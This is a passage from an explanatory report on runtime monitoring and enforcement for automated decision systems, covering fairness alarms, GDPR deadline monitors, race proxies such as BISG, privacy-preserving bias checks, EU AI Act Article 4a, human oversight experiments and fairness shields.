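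The number of alarms varied widely by model and dataset. Gupta and colleagues tested two ordinary models from earlier research on three standard datasets. On the COMPAS data, 55.4% of one model's decisions conflicted with an earlier similar case, compared with 1.8% of the other's. The rates were 23.2% and 0.1% on census data, and 2.9% and zero on German credit data. Training methods designed for fairness generally reduced these conflicts. No overseer could examine half of all decisions, so for a model like the first one on COMPAS, the alarms would mainly be a reason to replace it.

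Speed is unlikely to be a problem for files of this kind. One search method took between 0.3 and 1.2 milliseconds per decision on a laptop. Comparing each case with all earlier ones was even faster, though its advantage shrinks as the history grows. The researchers also ran the tool on 10.5 million artificial decisions to compare methods at that scale. On images with about 150,000 features, one method took 38 seconds per image, or 0.6 seconds when it divided the work among 16 parallel threads.

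The two teams disagree about whether invented people belong in the comparison. Gupta and colleagues argue that a flaw matters only if it affects cases the system actually receives. Biewer and colleagues reply that an applicant's chance of discovering unfair treatment shouldn't depend on whether the right person to compare them with happened to apply. Biewer and colleagues' argument seems stronger for someone contesting a decision, especially in a small office with few past cases. But a comparison with a real applicant is probably more persuasive evidence, because the office can dismiss an invented one as unrealistic.

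### Who chooses the measure of similarity?

The results so far depend on how the software measures distance. Biewer and colleagues averaged the squared differences across the five marks and took the square root. For their fairness tests, Gupta and colleagues used the largest difference in any single feature. With that measure, the distance between John and Synclair is 0.07 instead of 0.0313, and f allows a gap of 0.281. Their gap of 0.18 therefore no longer triggers an alarm, even though John and the hiring system are unchanged.

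The function f can also have unintended consequences. The one in the hiring example allows a gap of 0.081 at a distance of 0.01 but only about 0.041 just beyond that distance, so it allows a larger gap between nearly identical people than between people who are slightly less alike. The paper offers this function only as an illustration, but a real office could easily make the same mistake.

Other choices are moral, such as how much a career break should count. Suppose a woman has spent three years caring for her children and a man with otherwise identical qualifications has worked throughout. The monitor will flag a large gap between their scores if the measure leaves out the break, but not if it counts the break as a large difference. Dwork and colleagues suggested that software might learn the measure from data, but if those data are past decisions, it could also learn the old prejudices.

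Biewer and colleagues accept that no measure suits every setting. They propose writing the two distance measures and f into an explicit "fairness contract", which authorities or certifiers can examine, and having a competent overseer judge each alarm. This works well for false alarms, because the overseer can see when a counterpart is implausible, but less well for missed cases, because a gap that the contract permits never raises an alarm. An office could partly compensate by logging all the fairness scores and checking later whether low ones are concentrated in a particular group.

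### Turning a deadline into a formula

A monitor can check a legal deadline without a measure of similarity. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data deleted in certain circumstances. The organisation must act without undue delay and normally has a month to respond. To check such a duty automatically, engineers list the relevant events, have the system log them, and write the rule in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "once", "since" and "eventually" to ordinary logic.

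Arfelt, Basin and Debois, in *Monitoring the GDPR*, did this for parts of eight of the regulation's 99 articles. A simplified deletion rule, on the pattern of their rule for access requests, is:

```
deletion_request(record, person) IMPLIES
    EVENTUALLY[0, 30 days] delete(record, person)
```

The monitor reads the log, or trace, in order of time. Here is an invented one.

| Date | Event | Status |
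|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Ana requests deletion of record 17 | due by 31 March |
| 3 March | Ben requests deletion of record 18 | due by 2 April |
| 5 March | Cem requests deletion of record 19 | due by 4 April |
| 20 March | office deletes Ana's record 17 | Ana's request fulfilled |
| 22 March | office deletes record 91 by mistake | Cem's request still open |
| 10 April | office deletes Ben's record 18 | too late |

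The office violated the rule for Ben and Cem. Deleting Ben's record on 10 April doesn't undo the violation, and record 91 doesn't count for Cem because the numbers don't match. If the monitor got the date only from logged events, it would report neither violation until 10 April. With a daily clock signal, it could report Ben's on 3 April and Cem's on 5 April.

Small differences in wording matter. A rule requiring only that someone consent before her data is used would also allow uses after she had withdrawn her consent. Arfelt and colleagues therefore require that she has not withdrawn it since giving it, unless the organisation claims another legal ground.

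They also tested their rules on an industry log and found actual violations. Ordinary logs rarely contain an event called "revoke consent", so they first had to work out which recorded actions corresponded to the ones in the legal rules.

This approach could have caught Robodebt if somebody had written a suitable rule, such as one barring the agency from demanding repayment for a fortnight unless it had already recorded evidence of the person's earnings in that fortnight. Every debt based on averaging alone would have broken that rule, from the first day.

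### From checking rules to enforcing them

Software can also act before a deadline passes. In *Enforcing the GDPR*, Hublet, Basin and Krstić built an enforcer, a component that can cause or block certain actions in a running system. It can delete a record on request or stop an application from using data without permission.

An enforcer can't base its decisions on whether a deletion will "eventually" happen, so the researchers rewrote the rule to refer only to the past. The rule is now broken when a request reaches a certain age, at most 30 days, without a deletion. The software also tags each piece of personal data and applies the tag to any copies of the data and anything calculated from them. Without these tags, the enforcer might delete an address from one table and leave it in another.

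They tested the enforcer on three of their own web applications, for short public posts, conference management and health records. It added only modest running time and development work. *Mechanizing Privacy by Design* (Basin, Hublet and colleagues, 2025) proposes building such privacy rules into the models engineers use to design a system.

An enforcer that works correctly can still apply a rule that was written incorrectly. The most comprehensive formal version of the GDPR, called DAPRECO, contains more than 900 formulas. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, examined its formula for Article 7(1), which requires organisations that rely on consent to be able to prove that the person consented. As written, the formula imposed this duty only if the person gave consent at the moment the organisation processed the data, so an organisation that received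 consent on Monday and used the data on Tuesday would not have to prove consent.

Legal experts had reviewed this formula but missed the error, and the 2024 paper suggests two reasons why. Nobody had documented exactly what each event in the formula meant, and the notation for time was too complicated even for specialists. The correction required only the word "once", meaning at some point in the past or present. But no lawyers took part in the study, so the corrected version still needs legal review. The paper recommends that an engineer and a lawyer write such rules together, since neither can judge compliance alone.

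### Rules that lawyers and ethicists can write

Researchers working on social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules have developed a simpler language for this purpose. Each rule has the form "when this happens, then do that" and may include a time limit, exceptions beginning with "unless" and a fallback beginning with "otherwise". *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a robot that must call emergency support within two minutes of detecting a fall, with a separate instruction for the most serious emergencies.

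Software can check a set of these rules before anyone installs the system. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes checks for conflicts, where no system could always obey both rules, and for redundancy, where obeying one rule always means obeying another. For example, a welfare office's lawyer might want staff to tell claimants about a flag within two days, while its fraud team might forbid any contact for 14 days. The software would find the conflict, and the office would have to decide which rule takes priority.

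The results of these checks can be hard for non-engineers to read, so several groups have built tools to explain them. One such tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, helped people understand and resolve faulty rules, but the experiments involved only four people and four case studies (*LEGOS-SLEEC*, 2025).

Using the rules at runtime is more recent. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), one component collects a robot's sensor data, a separate server works out what the rules require, and another component instructs the robot to do it. Much of this research concerns care and hospital robots. A rule about notifying welfare claimants would probably be easier to check than one about responding to a fall, because the welfare office's software already records when it sends a letter.

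### "Reasonable" and "proportionate"

In the robot's rule, "most serious" means an emergency level above 4. The software can reliably check whether the level is above 4, but somebody still has to decide how to assign it. Engineers have the same problem when they try to formalise words such as "reasonable" or "proportionate". They can write a condition called "proportionate" into a formula, but its value has to come from a person or from another formula with the same problem.

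This limits GDPR monitoring where it would matter most for automated decisions. Arfelt and colleagues did not formalise the principle that organisations must process data fairly, or Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. They can check that an organisation has claimed a legal ground for using data and sent a notice, but not whether a court would accept that ground or whether the notice was adequate. Michigan's MiDAS would have passed the notice check even though its notices were uninformative.

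Arfelt and colleagues propose that people and software divide the work. Human auditors read a sample of the notices and judge their contents, while the monitor checks that everyone who should have received a notice did. This is sensible because no auditor can check millions of events by hand, but it works only if someone reads the sample.

Engineers can also replace a vague term with a stricter one. If an office required deletion within seven days, its monitor would catch many undue delays that a 30-day limit would miss. It would also flag some lawful delays, and records that another law requires the office to keep, unless the rule included exceptions.

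Baum and colleagues concede that, for discrimination, deciding whether different treatment is justified is largely impossible to formalise. They treat unfairness between similar cases as a proxy for discrimination and leave that judgment to the overseer. They also argue that the law requires tools like theirs when nothing else can make human oversight effective. That condition would be hard to establish for a monitor that nobody has yet tried on real applicants.

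## What can a monitor do when the data it needs are missing?

The monitors in the last two sections used complete logs, which recorded a group for every claim and, eventually, an outcome. Many deployers have neither kind of data, and the group they most need to watch may contain only a few dozen people. Partial remedies exist, but they reduce precision or privacy, and in Europe some of them had a doubtful legal basis until July 2026.

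### Guessing race from a surname and an address

American lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race unless the loan is a mortgage. Regulators and lenders who want to look for discrimination therefore often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Meta relies on inferred race in its advertising system too. BISG starts from the racial make-up of everyone with a given surname and updates it with the person's address:

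P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (sum of the same product over all races)

Here P(area | race) is the share of a racial group's whole population that lives in the area. *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), which explains the method used by the CFPB, the American consumer finance regulator, gives the example of someone named Smith who lives in California.

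| | Share of all Smiths | Share of the group living in California | Probability for this Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 72.00% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 16.61% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 5.37% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 3.54% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 1.65% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.83% |

For the second row, the product is 0.2222 × 0.0603, or 0.0134. The six products add up to about 0.081, which gives a probability of 16.6%. This is lower than the probability based on the surname alone, because only 6% of Black adults live in California, compared with 12% of all adults. A real analysis uses a much smaller area than a state.

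The formula assumes that surname is unrelated to address among people of the same race. Relatives who share a surname and live near one another violate this assumption.

The CFPB tested the method on 190,435 mortgage applicants who had reported their race. A randomly chosen Black applicant had a higher estimated probability of being Black than a randomly chosen non-Black applicant 95% of the time. For American Indian and multiracial applicants, the estimates had almost no correlation with the race they had reported. The CFPB also had to leave out 12% of the applicants in its original sample, nearly all because their surnames were not on the census list.

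A monitor can use the probabilities directly, counting this Smith as 0.17 of a Black applicant and 0.72 of a white one. Some analysts instead assign people to a group only if their probability of belonging to it is at least 80%. In the CFPB's sample, this rule counted 8,314 Hispanic applicants, although 11,073 had reported being Hispanic. It did worse for Black applicants. Only 39% of those who reported being Black reached the 80% threshold.

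### Proxy errors can hide a gap or exaggerate it

In the welfare example, the office flags 36% of group B and 23% of group A. Suppose it has to guess the groups, and 20% of the people it labels B really belong to A, while 10% of those it labels A belong to B. The monitor then calculates:

- group B: 0.8 × 36% + 0.2 × 23% = 33.4%
- group A: 0.9 × 23% + 0.1 × 36% = 24.3%

If errors in the group labels are unrelated to who gets a flag, the measured gap equals the true gap × (1 − a − b), where a and b are the shares of wrong labels in the two groups. For example, if a and b add up to 0.3, a true gap of 13 points is measured as 9.1 points, and detecting it takes about twice as many decisions.

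When a proxy's errors are correlated with the flags, they can instead make the gap between groups look larger than it is. Imagine two neighbourhoods of 1,000 people, where everyone belongs to group A or group B. The first is 60% group B, and the office flags 30% of its residents. The second is 40% group B, and the office flags 10%. Within each neighbourhood, both groups are flagged at the same rate. Overall, the office flags 22% of group B and 18% of group A, a gap of 4 percentage points. If a proxy assigned everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group, the measured gap would be 20 points.

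Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found both effects in one dataset. They took 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race and assigned each one the average car insurance premium for their postal area, age and gender. They then compared the racial gaps in premiums based on reported race with the gaps based on race estimated by a version of BISG that also uses first names. The middle column isolates the effect of mixing up the groups.

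| Extra monthly premium compared with white voters | Reported race | Effect of mixing alone | Proxy race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

Mixing alone would have reduced the estimated gap for Black voters by more than a third. But the proxy's errors depended on an area's racial make-up, which also correlated with premiums, and the final estimate was 29% too high. The premiums were local averages for a standard driver, so location probably matters more here than it would in a lender's records of individual loans.

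Other studies also differ on the direction of the error. According to *STRATA* (2025), Greenwald and colleagues found that proxy errors biased measured approval gaps in small-business lending by up to 43%. Xin and colleagues say those errors understated the gaps, but also cite two mortgage studies in which the proxy tended to exaggerate them. A more accurate proxy may not help much, because *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) cites earlier work that found only a weak relationship between a proxy's accuracy and how well it estimates a gap. To find out which way its own proxy errs, a deployer needs the true answers for at least some of its applicants.

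In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023) conclude that BISG generally understates racial gaps, and they propose a correction. The correction assumes that, among people who have the same race and address and are alike in other recorded respects, surname is unrelated to the outcome. In a test on party registration in North Carolina, it cut the error by up to 84%. The assumption would fail for a hiring system that marks people down for foreign-sounding names, a form of discrimination that some monitors need to detect.

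A more cautious monitor would report a range. Suppose a neighbourhood has 50 people from each group, and the office flags 20 of its residents without recording their group. All 20 could belong to A or all 20 to B, so the gap between the groups' rates could be as large as 40 percentage points in either direction. If 95 of the 100 residents belong to B, at least 15 of the 20 flagged residents must too, so group B's rate is between 16% and 21%, but group A's could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Xin and colleagues cite work by Kallus, Mao and Zhou on calculating the narrowest range the available data allow.

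Xin and colleagues recommend treating a proxy-based result as a diagnostic in enforcement, which seems right. In 2013, American regulators began a series of car-loan cases that relied on inferred race, and ordered the lender Ally to pay $80 million. The regulators' method of inferring race sorts most large groups well, so Republican congressional staff were too harsh when they later called it "junk science". But an estimate that can be wrong in either direction is weak support for a penalty on its own.

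### Getting the true answers

The welfare office could ask claimants which group they belong to and let them decline, but those who reply may differ from those who don't. For example, claimants with a flag may have less reason to trust the office. If only 20% of group B's flagged claimants replied, compared with 40% of its unflagged claimants, the group's measured rate would fall from 36% to 22%. If group A's replies did not depend on flags, its measured rate would stay at 23%, hiding the 13-point gap. Asking before the decision and keeping the answers from caseworkers both help. Even then, a 30% response from 1,600 claimants would leave about 240 people in each of two equal groups, and the margin on the gap would be 19 points by the simple formula used earlier.

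Another option is a trusted third party that already holds the information, such as a statistics office. The deployer sends it coded claim numbers and decisions, and it returns only the rate for each group. Xin and colleagues consider such intermediaries potentially more reliable than proxies. But they need funding, and one that links everyone's ethnicity to their benefit claims is an attractive target for data thieves.

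Encrypted computation removes the need to trust one body with the data. In a simple version, a claimant in group B encodes her membership as 1 and splits it into two random-looking numbers, such as 7,340 and 2,661. These add up to 10,001, which counts as 1 because the arithmetic starts again at 10,000, as a clock does at 12. A claimant in group A does the same with 0. One number goes to the welfare office and the other to a university, and neither number alone reveals the claimant's group. Each body then adds up its numbers for the flagged claims. Adding the two totals in the same way gives the number of flagged claims from group B, without either body learning who belongs to it.

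This works only if the two bodies do not pool their records. Complicated statistics also take more computing, and nobody can inspect individual records to find out why a figure looks odd. The totals can reveal information about individuals. If the office flags one more claimant on Tuesday and group B's total rises by one, anyone who knows who that claimant is can tell that she belongs to group B.

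Differential privacy deals with this leak by adding random noise to published figures. It guarantees that one person's data can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^γ, where a smaller γ means more privacy. With γ = 0.1, the usual noise changes a single count by no more than about 30 people 95% of the time. An error of 30 people is 3 percentage points in a group of 1,000 but 60 points in a group of 50, so the method is least accurate for the smallest groups.

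Publishing more often also requires more noise, because each release uses up some of the protection. If γ may total at most 1 over a year, an office that publishes one count a month must add noise of up to about 36 people to each count. With daily counts, the simplest method needs about 1,100, although better methods for running totals need much less. A third party could instead run the monitor and report only alarms, which reveals far less than a daily table.

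### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A lender finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the system's own decisions determine which outcomes anyone will see.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 600 | 400 |
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 360 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 400 | 600 |

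In both groups, 90% of borrowers repay, so a monitor that uses only data on completed loans would find no gap in repayment. Those data do not show whether creditworthy applicants in the two groups had the same chance of a loan. The lender approved 100% of the creditworthy applicants in each group if none of those it refused would have repaid, but only 57% in group A and 38% in group B if all of them would have. Assuming that refused applicants would repay at no higher a rate than approved ones raises these lower limits only to 60% and 40%.

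Random checks narrow the range much more. Suppose the lender lends to 50 randomly chosen refused applicants from each group, and 25 repay in group A and 35 in group B. It can estimate that 200 of group A's refused applicants and 420 of group B's were creditworthy. Its approval rates for creditworthy people would then be 73% (540/740) in group A and 46% (360/780) in group B. Allowing for chance in each sample, the ranges are about 68–79% and 42–51%, so the gap is clear after 100 extra loans.

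The lender makes 40 bad loans to learn this, and the 40 borrowers may end up worse off than if it had refused them. In welfare screening, people who have done nothing wrong have to produce bank statements because they were randomly selected. An office can make random checks lighter than ordinary investigations, for instance by reviewing records it already holds, but a lighter check finds fewer errors.

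A monitor can sometimes fill in missing outcomes by using existing differences in how strict decision-makers are. The bail study by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared lenient and strict judges whose cases were assigned more or less at random. The lenient judges released people whom the strict ones would probably have jailed, so the study could include how those people behaved. Even the most lenient judges jailed some defendants, and how those defendants would have behaved if released remains unknown. A welfare office could compare its caseworkers in the same way, provided that nobody gives the difficult files to the strictest ones.

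Selective labels can also distort the data for the next model. Suppose 10% of claims contain errors in each of two districts, but the office investigates 200 claims in the first and 100 in the second. It finds 20 errors in the first and 10 in the second. If it divides each year's investigations in proportion to the errors it found the year before, the first district will keep getting twice as many, and each year's records will appear to justify the split. If it instead sends all its spare investigators to the district with the most recorded errors, the imbalance will grow.

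To break the loop, the office can record why it opened each investigation and give random checks extra weight. If it checks a random 2% of unflagged claims, each error it finds represents about 50 errors among all unflagged claims. Six errors in 196 random checks would suggest about 300 missed errors, although with so few cases the true number could be roughly 110 to 650.

Late outcomes cause a different distortion, because some outcomes often take longer to confirm than others. A three-year loan can default in its fourth month, but nobody can confirm full repayment until the end. After six months, a monitor that counts only finished loans might report a default rate of 100%. The usual remedy is to compare loans of the same age, for example by calculating the share of each group's January loans that had defaulted by July. In welfare, if claimants from abroad need longer to get the documents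 that clear them, early figures will leave out the wrongful flags against them. A monitor should therefore report how many cases are still open in each group.

### Small groups and too many tests

Comparing only large groups can hide serious harm. Suppose an office handles equal numbers of migrant women, migrant men, non-migrant women and non-migrant men. If it flags 20% of the migrant women and 20% of the non-migrant men, and nobody else, its flagging rate is 10% for women, men, migrants and non-migrants alike. This is an extreme version of what Hans de Zwart warned Amsterdam about.

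Checking every combination of traits quickly becomes unmanageable. With two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups and disability recorded as yes or no, there are 80 full combinations, so Amsterdam's 1,600 applications would average 20 per combination. If the office also checks broader groups, such as all women over 60, there are 269 groups to test. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, a perfectly fair system would still produce about 13 on average.

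The correction described earlier, dividing the 5% among all the tests, makes real harm much easier to miss. Suppose the office flags 10% of claimants overall but 20% of one group of 50 people. If the monitor tested only this group, it would raise an alarm at 10 flags and have a 56% chance of catching the problem. With the correction, it needs 15 flags, and the chance drops to 6%.

Offices can make this trade less painful in several ways:

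- They can accept some false alarms. Instead of trying to avoid even one, the Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of alarms that are false, say to 10%. This makes sense if a false alarm costs an analyst an afternoon, and less sense if it shuts down the system.
- They can search first and test later. An analyst looks through January's data for the five most worrying groups, then tests only those on February's. If the group of 50 is among the five and has 50 new members in February, the chance of catching the problem rises from 6% to 42%.
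- They can wait longer. With the betting method described earlier, a sceptic testing one of 269 groups has to turn 1 into 5,380 instead of 20. Because her wealth grows exponentially, this takes a little under three times as many decisions.

Some statistical models also pull each small group's estimate towards the overall average. This keeps the estimates from swinging widely, but it can hide a real difference in how the system treats a small group. For a group of 12 people, none of these methods will help much, and reading the 12 files is probably a better use of time.

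### When EU law allows sensitive data in bias checks

European data protection law generally forbids organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and nationality are not on the list, so an office can monitor those under the ordinary rules. Guessing ethnicity from surnames probably does not avoid the ban, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the ban can also cover information that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait.

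Article 10(5) of the original AI Act created an exception for bias detection and correction, but only for providers of high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many tools used in hiring, credit and welfare. A deployer that wanted to monitor a product it had bought needed another legal ground, such as explicit consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. Deployers of high-risk systems may now use the exception, as may providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The regulation's preamble mentions tools that score applications for public permits or licences.

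For these newly included organisations, the processing must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article adds "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which describes the feedback loop between the two districts. It also states that it does not oblige them to look for bias. All users of the exception must meet six conditions:

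- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data technically and protects them with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
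- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

The European Commission had proposed omitting the word "strictly", using "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. In the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the board of Europe's data protection authorities and the supervisor of the EU's own institutions supported the wider exception in principle, but asked lawmakers to restore strict necessity throughout. The European Parliament also voted for that standard, by 569 to 45, according to its summary *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, and the final text applies it to everyone. The authorities had also wanted to limit the exception for lower-risk systems to cases where the potential harm from bias is sufficiently serious.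 The final text refers to the kinds of harm but doesn't set a threshold for how serious they must be.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, opposed the change. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), its joint paper with Amnesty International and others, argues that the exception will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. It also warns that AI tools can re-identify people in pseudonymised data, and that regulators will find it harder to notice misuse in systems exempt from most of the AI Act. The last objection is only partly convincing, because data protection authorities can still supervise how any organisation uses the exception. However, they would first have to know that an organisation is using it, and a lower-risk system leaves fewer documents for them to find. The risk of re-identification is a good reason to hold as little data as possible.

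With a simple group monitor, the office can delete a person's ethnicity as soon as the group's running total has been updated. A monitor of error rates has to keep that information until the outcome is known, which took two years in the COMPAS example. A tool like Clemont, which compares each case with all earlier ones, would keep it even longer if it compared people by ethnicity.

The ban on sharing also makes it risky for a deployer to give ethnicity data to a trusted third party. Using a third party that already holds the data and returns only totals looks safer. Article 4a does not specify when a permanent monitor has "corrected" a bias, so a cautious deployer would set a short retention period and rely on that instead.

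## Should a monitor only warn, or may it change decisions?

Suppose the welfare office has found a lawful way to record people's groups, and its monitor raises an alarm because the system has flagged 36% of group B and 23% of group A. The office can pass the alarm to a member of staff, who investigates and decides what to change. It can pause the system until someone finds the cause. It can also let software change some upcoming decisions until the gap is small again.

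An alarm doesn't explain why a gap exists, so it seems natural to ask a person to investigate. That works only if people act on warnings about a biased system, and experiments give some reason to doubt that they do.

### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this on professionals in Italy and Germany in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could, which stood in for a job. Each also received 100 units of experimental money, which stood in for a loan. The money grew to 300 units, and the applicant chose how much to give back to the lender.

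The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which reduced accuracy from about 91% to 84.5%. The team had first tried the bias removal methods in the *AI Fairness 360* toolkit, but could not get satisfactory results for both characteristics at once.

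Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made 12 choices between two applicants. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. Those with AI advice saw how much each trait had raised or lowered an applicant's grade. The researchers also told those with a generic model that relying on it might lead to discrimination.

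According to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues, the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. Choosing between two applicants at random would match the advice 50% of the time, so neither kind of model had much influence. Even so, the advice changed which gender the professionals favoured. They somewhat favoured women without AI, showed no preference with a fair model, and favoured men with a generic model, which itself strongly favoured men. The fair models did not reduce bias by nationality.

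The warning about discrimination was the experiment's closest equivalent to a monitor's alarm, and people who received it followed the AI as often as people who did not. The warning may still have had an effect that the experiment could not detect, because everyone who used a generic model received it. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about equally with either kind of model and with none. This eases the worry that prejudiced people would use a fair model as a baseline and then adjust its advice more precisely to suit themselves.

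In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on how their choices turned out. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a similar experiment at the University of Washington. In each of four rounds, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five had equal credentials, and names or memberships signalled their race. Participants had no AI advice in the first round, then received simulated advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices tended to mirror the bias in the advice.

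Both experiments tested people who review one decision at a time, and nobody can see a gap of 13 percentage points in a single file. An analyst who receives an alarm about a gap between groups can compare hundreds of files, look for the rule or feature causing it, and ask a manager to change it. So the experiments are good evidence against relying on caseworkers to filter out a model's bias, but much weaker evidence against alarms. They also suggest that an alarm should go to someone with the authority to change the system, along with instructions on what to check.

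### What happens during a pause?

Pausing makes most sense when continuing is clearly worse than any alternative. Robodebt produced more invalid debts every month, and an agency could have stopped issuing them without replacing them. Most offices can't just stop making decisions, because applicants still need an answer.

When Amsterdam ended its pilot, it went back to caseworkers, who had a bias of their own. An office that pauses a system because it flags one group more often than another should therefore know how large that gap is under the procedure that replaces it. If caseworkers flag 40% of group B and 20% of group A, pausing a system with a smaller gap makes the disparity worse.

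False alarms also matter more if each one stops the system. An office that ran the monthly tests described earlier would probably pause a fair system at least once in 20 months, so it needs a test designed for continuous checking.

An office that pauses a model can still learn from it by letting it run in the background. The software keeps recording whom it would have flagged, while caseworkers decide without seeing the results. The monitor can then check whether a repair has narrowed the gap before the model affects anyone again. The office can also compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications, a comparison Amsterdam lacked during its pilot. It doesn't learn what an investigation would have found in the applications that only the model flagged, because nobody investigates them.

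### Enforcers and the price of a correction

An enforcer, or shield, changes decisions while the system runs to keep a property within set limits. The GDPR enforcer described earlier could delete a specific record to meet its deadline. An enforcer for group fairness has no single decision to correct, because a gap between groups results from many decisions. It can close the gap only by changing the results of people who happen to apply next.

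Suppose the office has decided 1,000 claims from each group, with 360 flags in group B and 230 in group A, and allows a gap of 5 percentage points. If group A's rate stays at 23%, the enforcer has to bring group B's rate down from 36% to 28%. To do that, it would have to let the next 286 group B claims through without a flag, whatever the files contain. This would cancel about 103 flags but would not help the 360 people already flagged.

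The enforcer could instead close the gap by flagging the next 116 group A claims. About 89 of those would come from people the model had cleared.

Designers guide this choice by assigning a number, the intervention cost, to each changed decision. An unchanged decision has a cost of zero. Cano and colleagues point out that some changes are more serious than others, so the cost may depend on the case. The costs designers choose determine who bears the burden of the correction. If every change in the welfare example has a cost of 1, flagging more of group A has the lower total, at 89 against 103. An office that wants to avoid needless investigations would have to assign a much higher cost to an added flag than to a cancelled one.

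### How a fairness shield works

Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, developed enforcers that keep the gap within a limit at the end of a fixed number of decisions, at the lowest expected cost. The calculation runs backwards from the last decision. At the end, the remaining cost is zero if the gap is within the limit and infinite if it is not. Before that,

remaining cost = average over possible next applicants of min(cost after keeping the decision, c + cost after changing it),

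where c is the intervention cost for that applicant.

For example, suppose a company considers ten applicants from each of two groups and allows a gap of 15 percentage points between their acceptance rates. It has accepted five of the ten in group A and three of the first eight in group B, so it has to accept at least one of the last two. The model accepts 30% of group B applicants, and the shield tries to change as few decisions as possible. If the model rejects the ninth applicant, the shield can override that decision, which is one change. If the shield waits, there is a 30% chance that the model will accept the tenth applicant anyway, so the expected number of changes is 0.7, and the shield therefore waits. If the model also rejects the tenth applicant, the shield accepts her, even if the ninth was better.

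A shield can avoid this if its costs reflect the model's confidence. If the ninth applicant were a borderline case with a cost of 0.5 and the tenth had an average cost of 1, the shield would accept the ninth. In the published experiments, however, every change had the same cost.

For statistical parity, the shield only has to store the number of applicants and acceptances in each group, not every past decision, so computing a shield for 100 decisions took about a second. It also needs an estimate of who will apply and what the model will recommend. If the estimate is bad, the shield interferes more than necessary, but the limit still holds.

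The researchers tested shields on four standard datasets, including COMPAS and German credit data, with limits of 5 to 20 points on the gap. They trained models with one ordinary method and four designed for fairness. Models with a shield never exceeded the limit. Without one, they exceeded it in 44% of cases over 100 decisions for statistical parity, and in 65% of cases over 75 decisions for equal opportunity. Equal opportunity compares the acceptance rates of people who deserve acceptance.

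The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the fairness metric. With a limit of 10 points, shields for statistical parity reduced accuracy by less than 9 percentage points on average in every combination of model and dataset. For equal opportunity, the loss was above 50 points in some combinations, enough to make a model useless. Models trained to be fair generally needed fewer corrections, so removing bias before launch reduces how much a shield has to intervene.

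A gap measured over 100 decisions is also often due to chance. If a system accepts half of each group on average and sees 50 people from each, the observed gap will exceed 10 points about 27% of the time. A good monitor would wait for more evidence before raising an alarm. A shield changes people's results anyway, because it is designed to limit the observed gap, whatever the cause. The researchers defend this focus by noting that regulators often assess fairness over a quarter or a year. That is a reasonable concern for a company facing an 80% test, but limiting the observed gap means overriding a fair system's decisions because of random variation.

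Nor do fair periods always add up to a fair year. Suppose a company has a limit of 10 points and considers 100 people in each of two periods:

| | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 90 (1%) | 9 points |
| Second period | 89 of 90 (99%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 9 points |
| Both periods | 90 of 100 (90%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 80 points |

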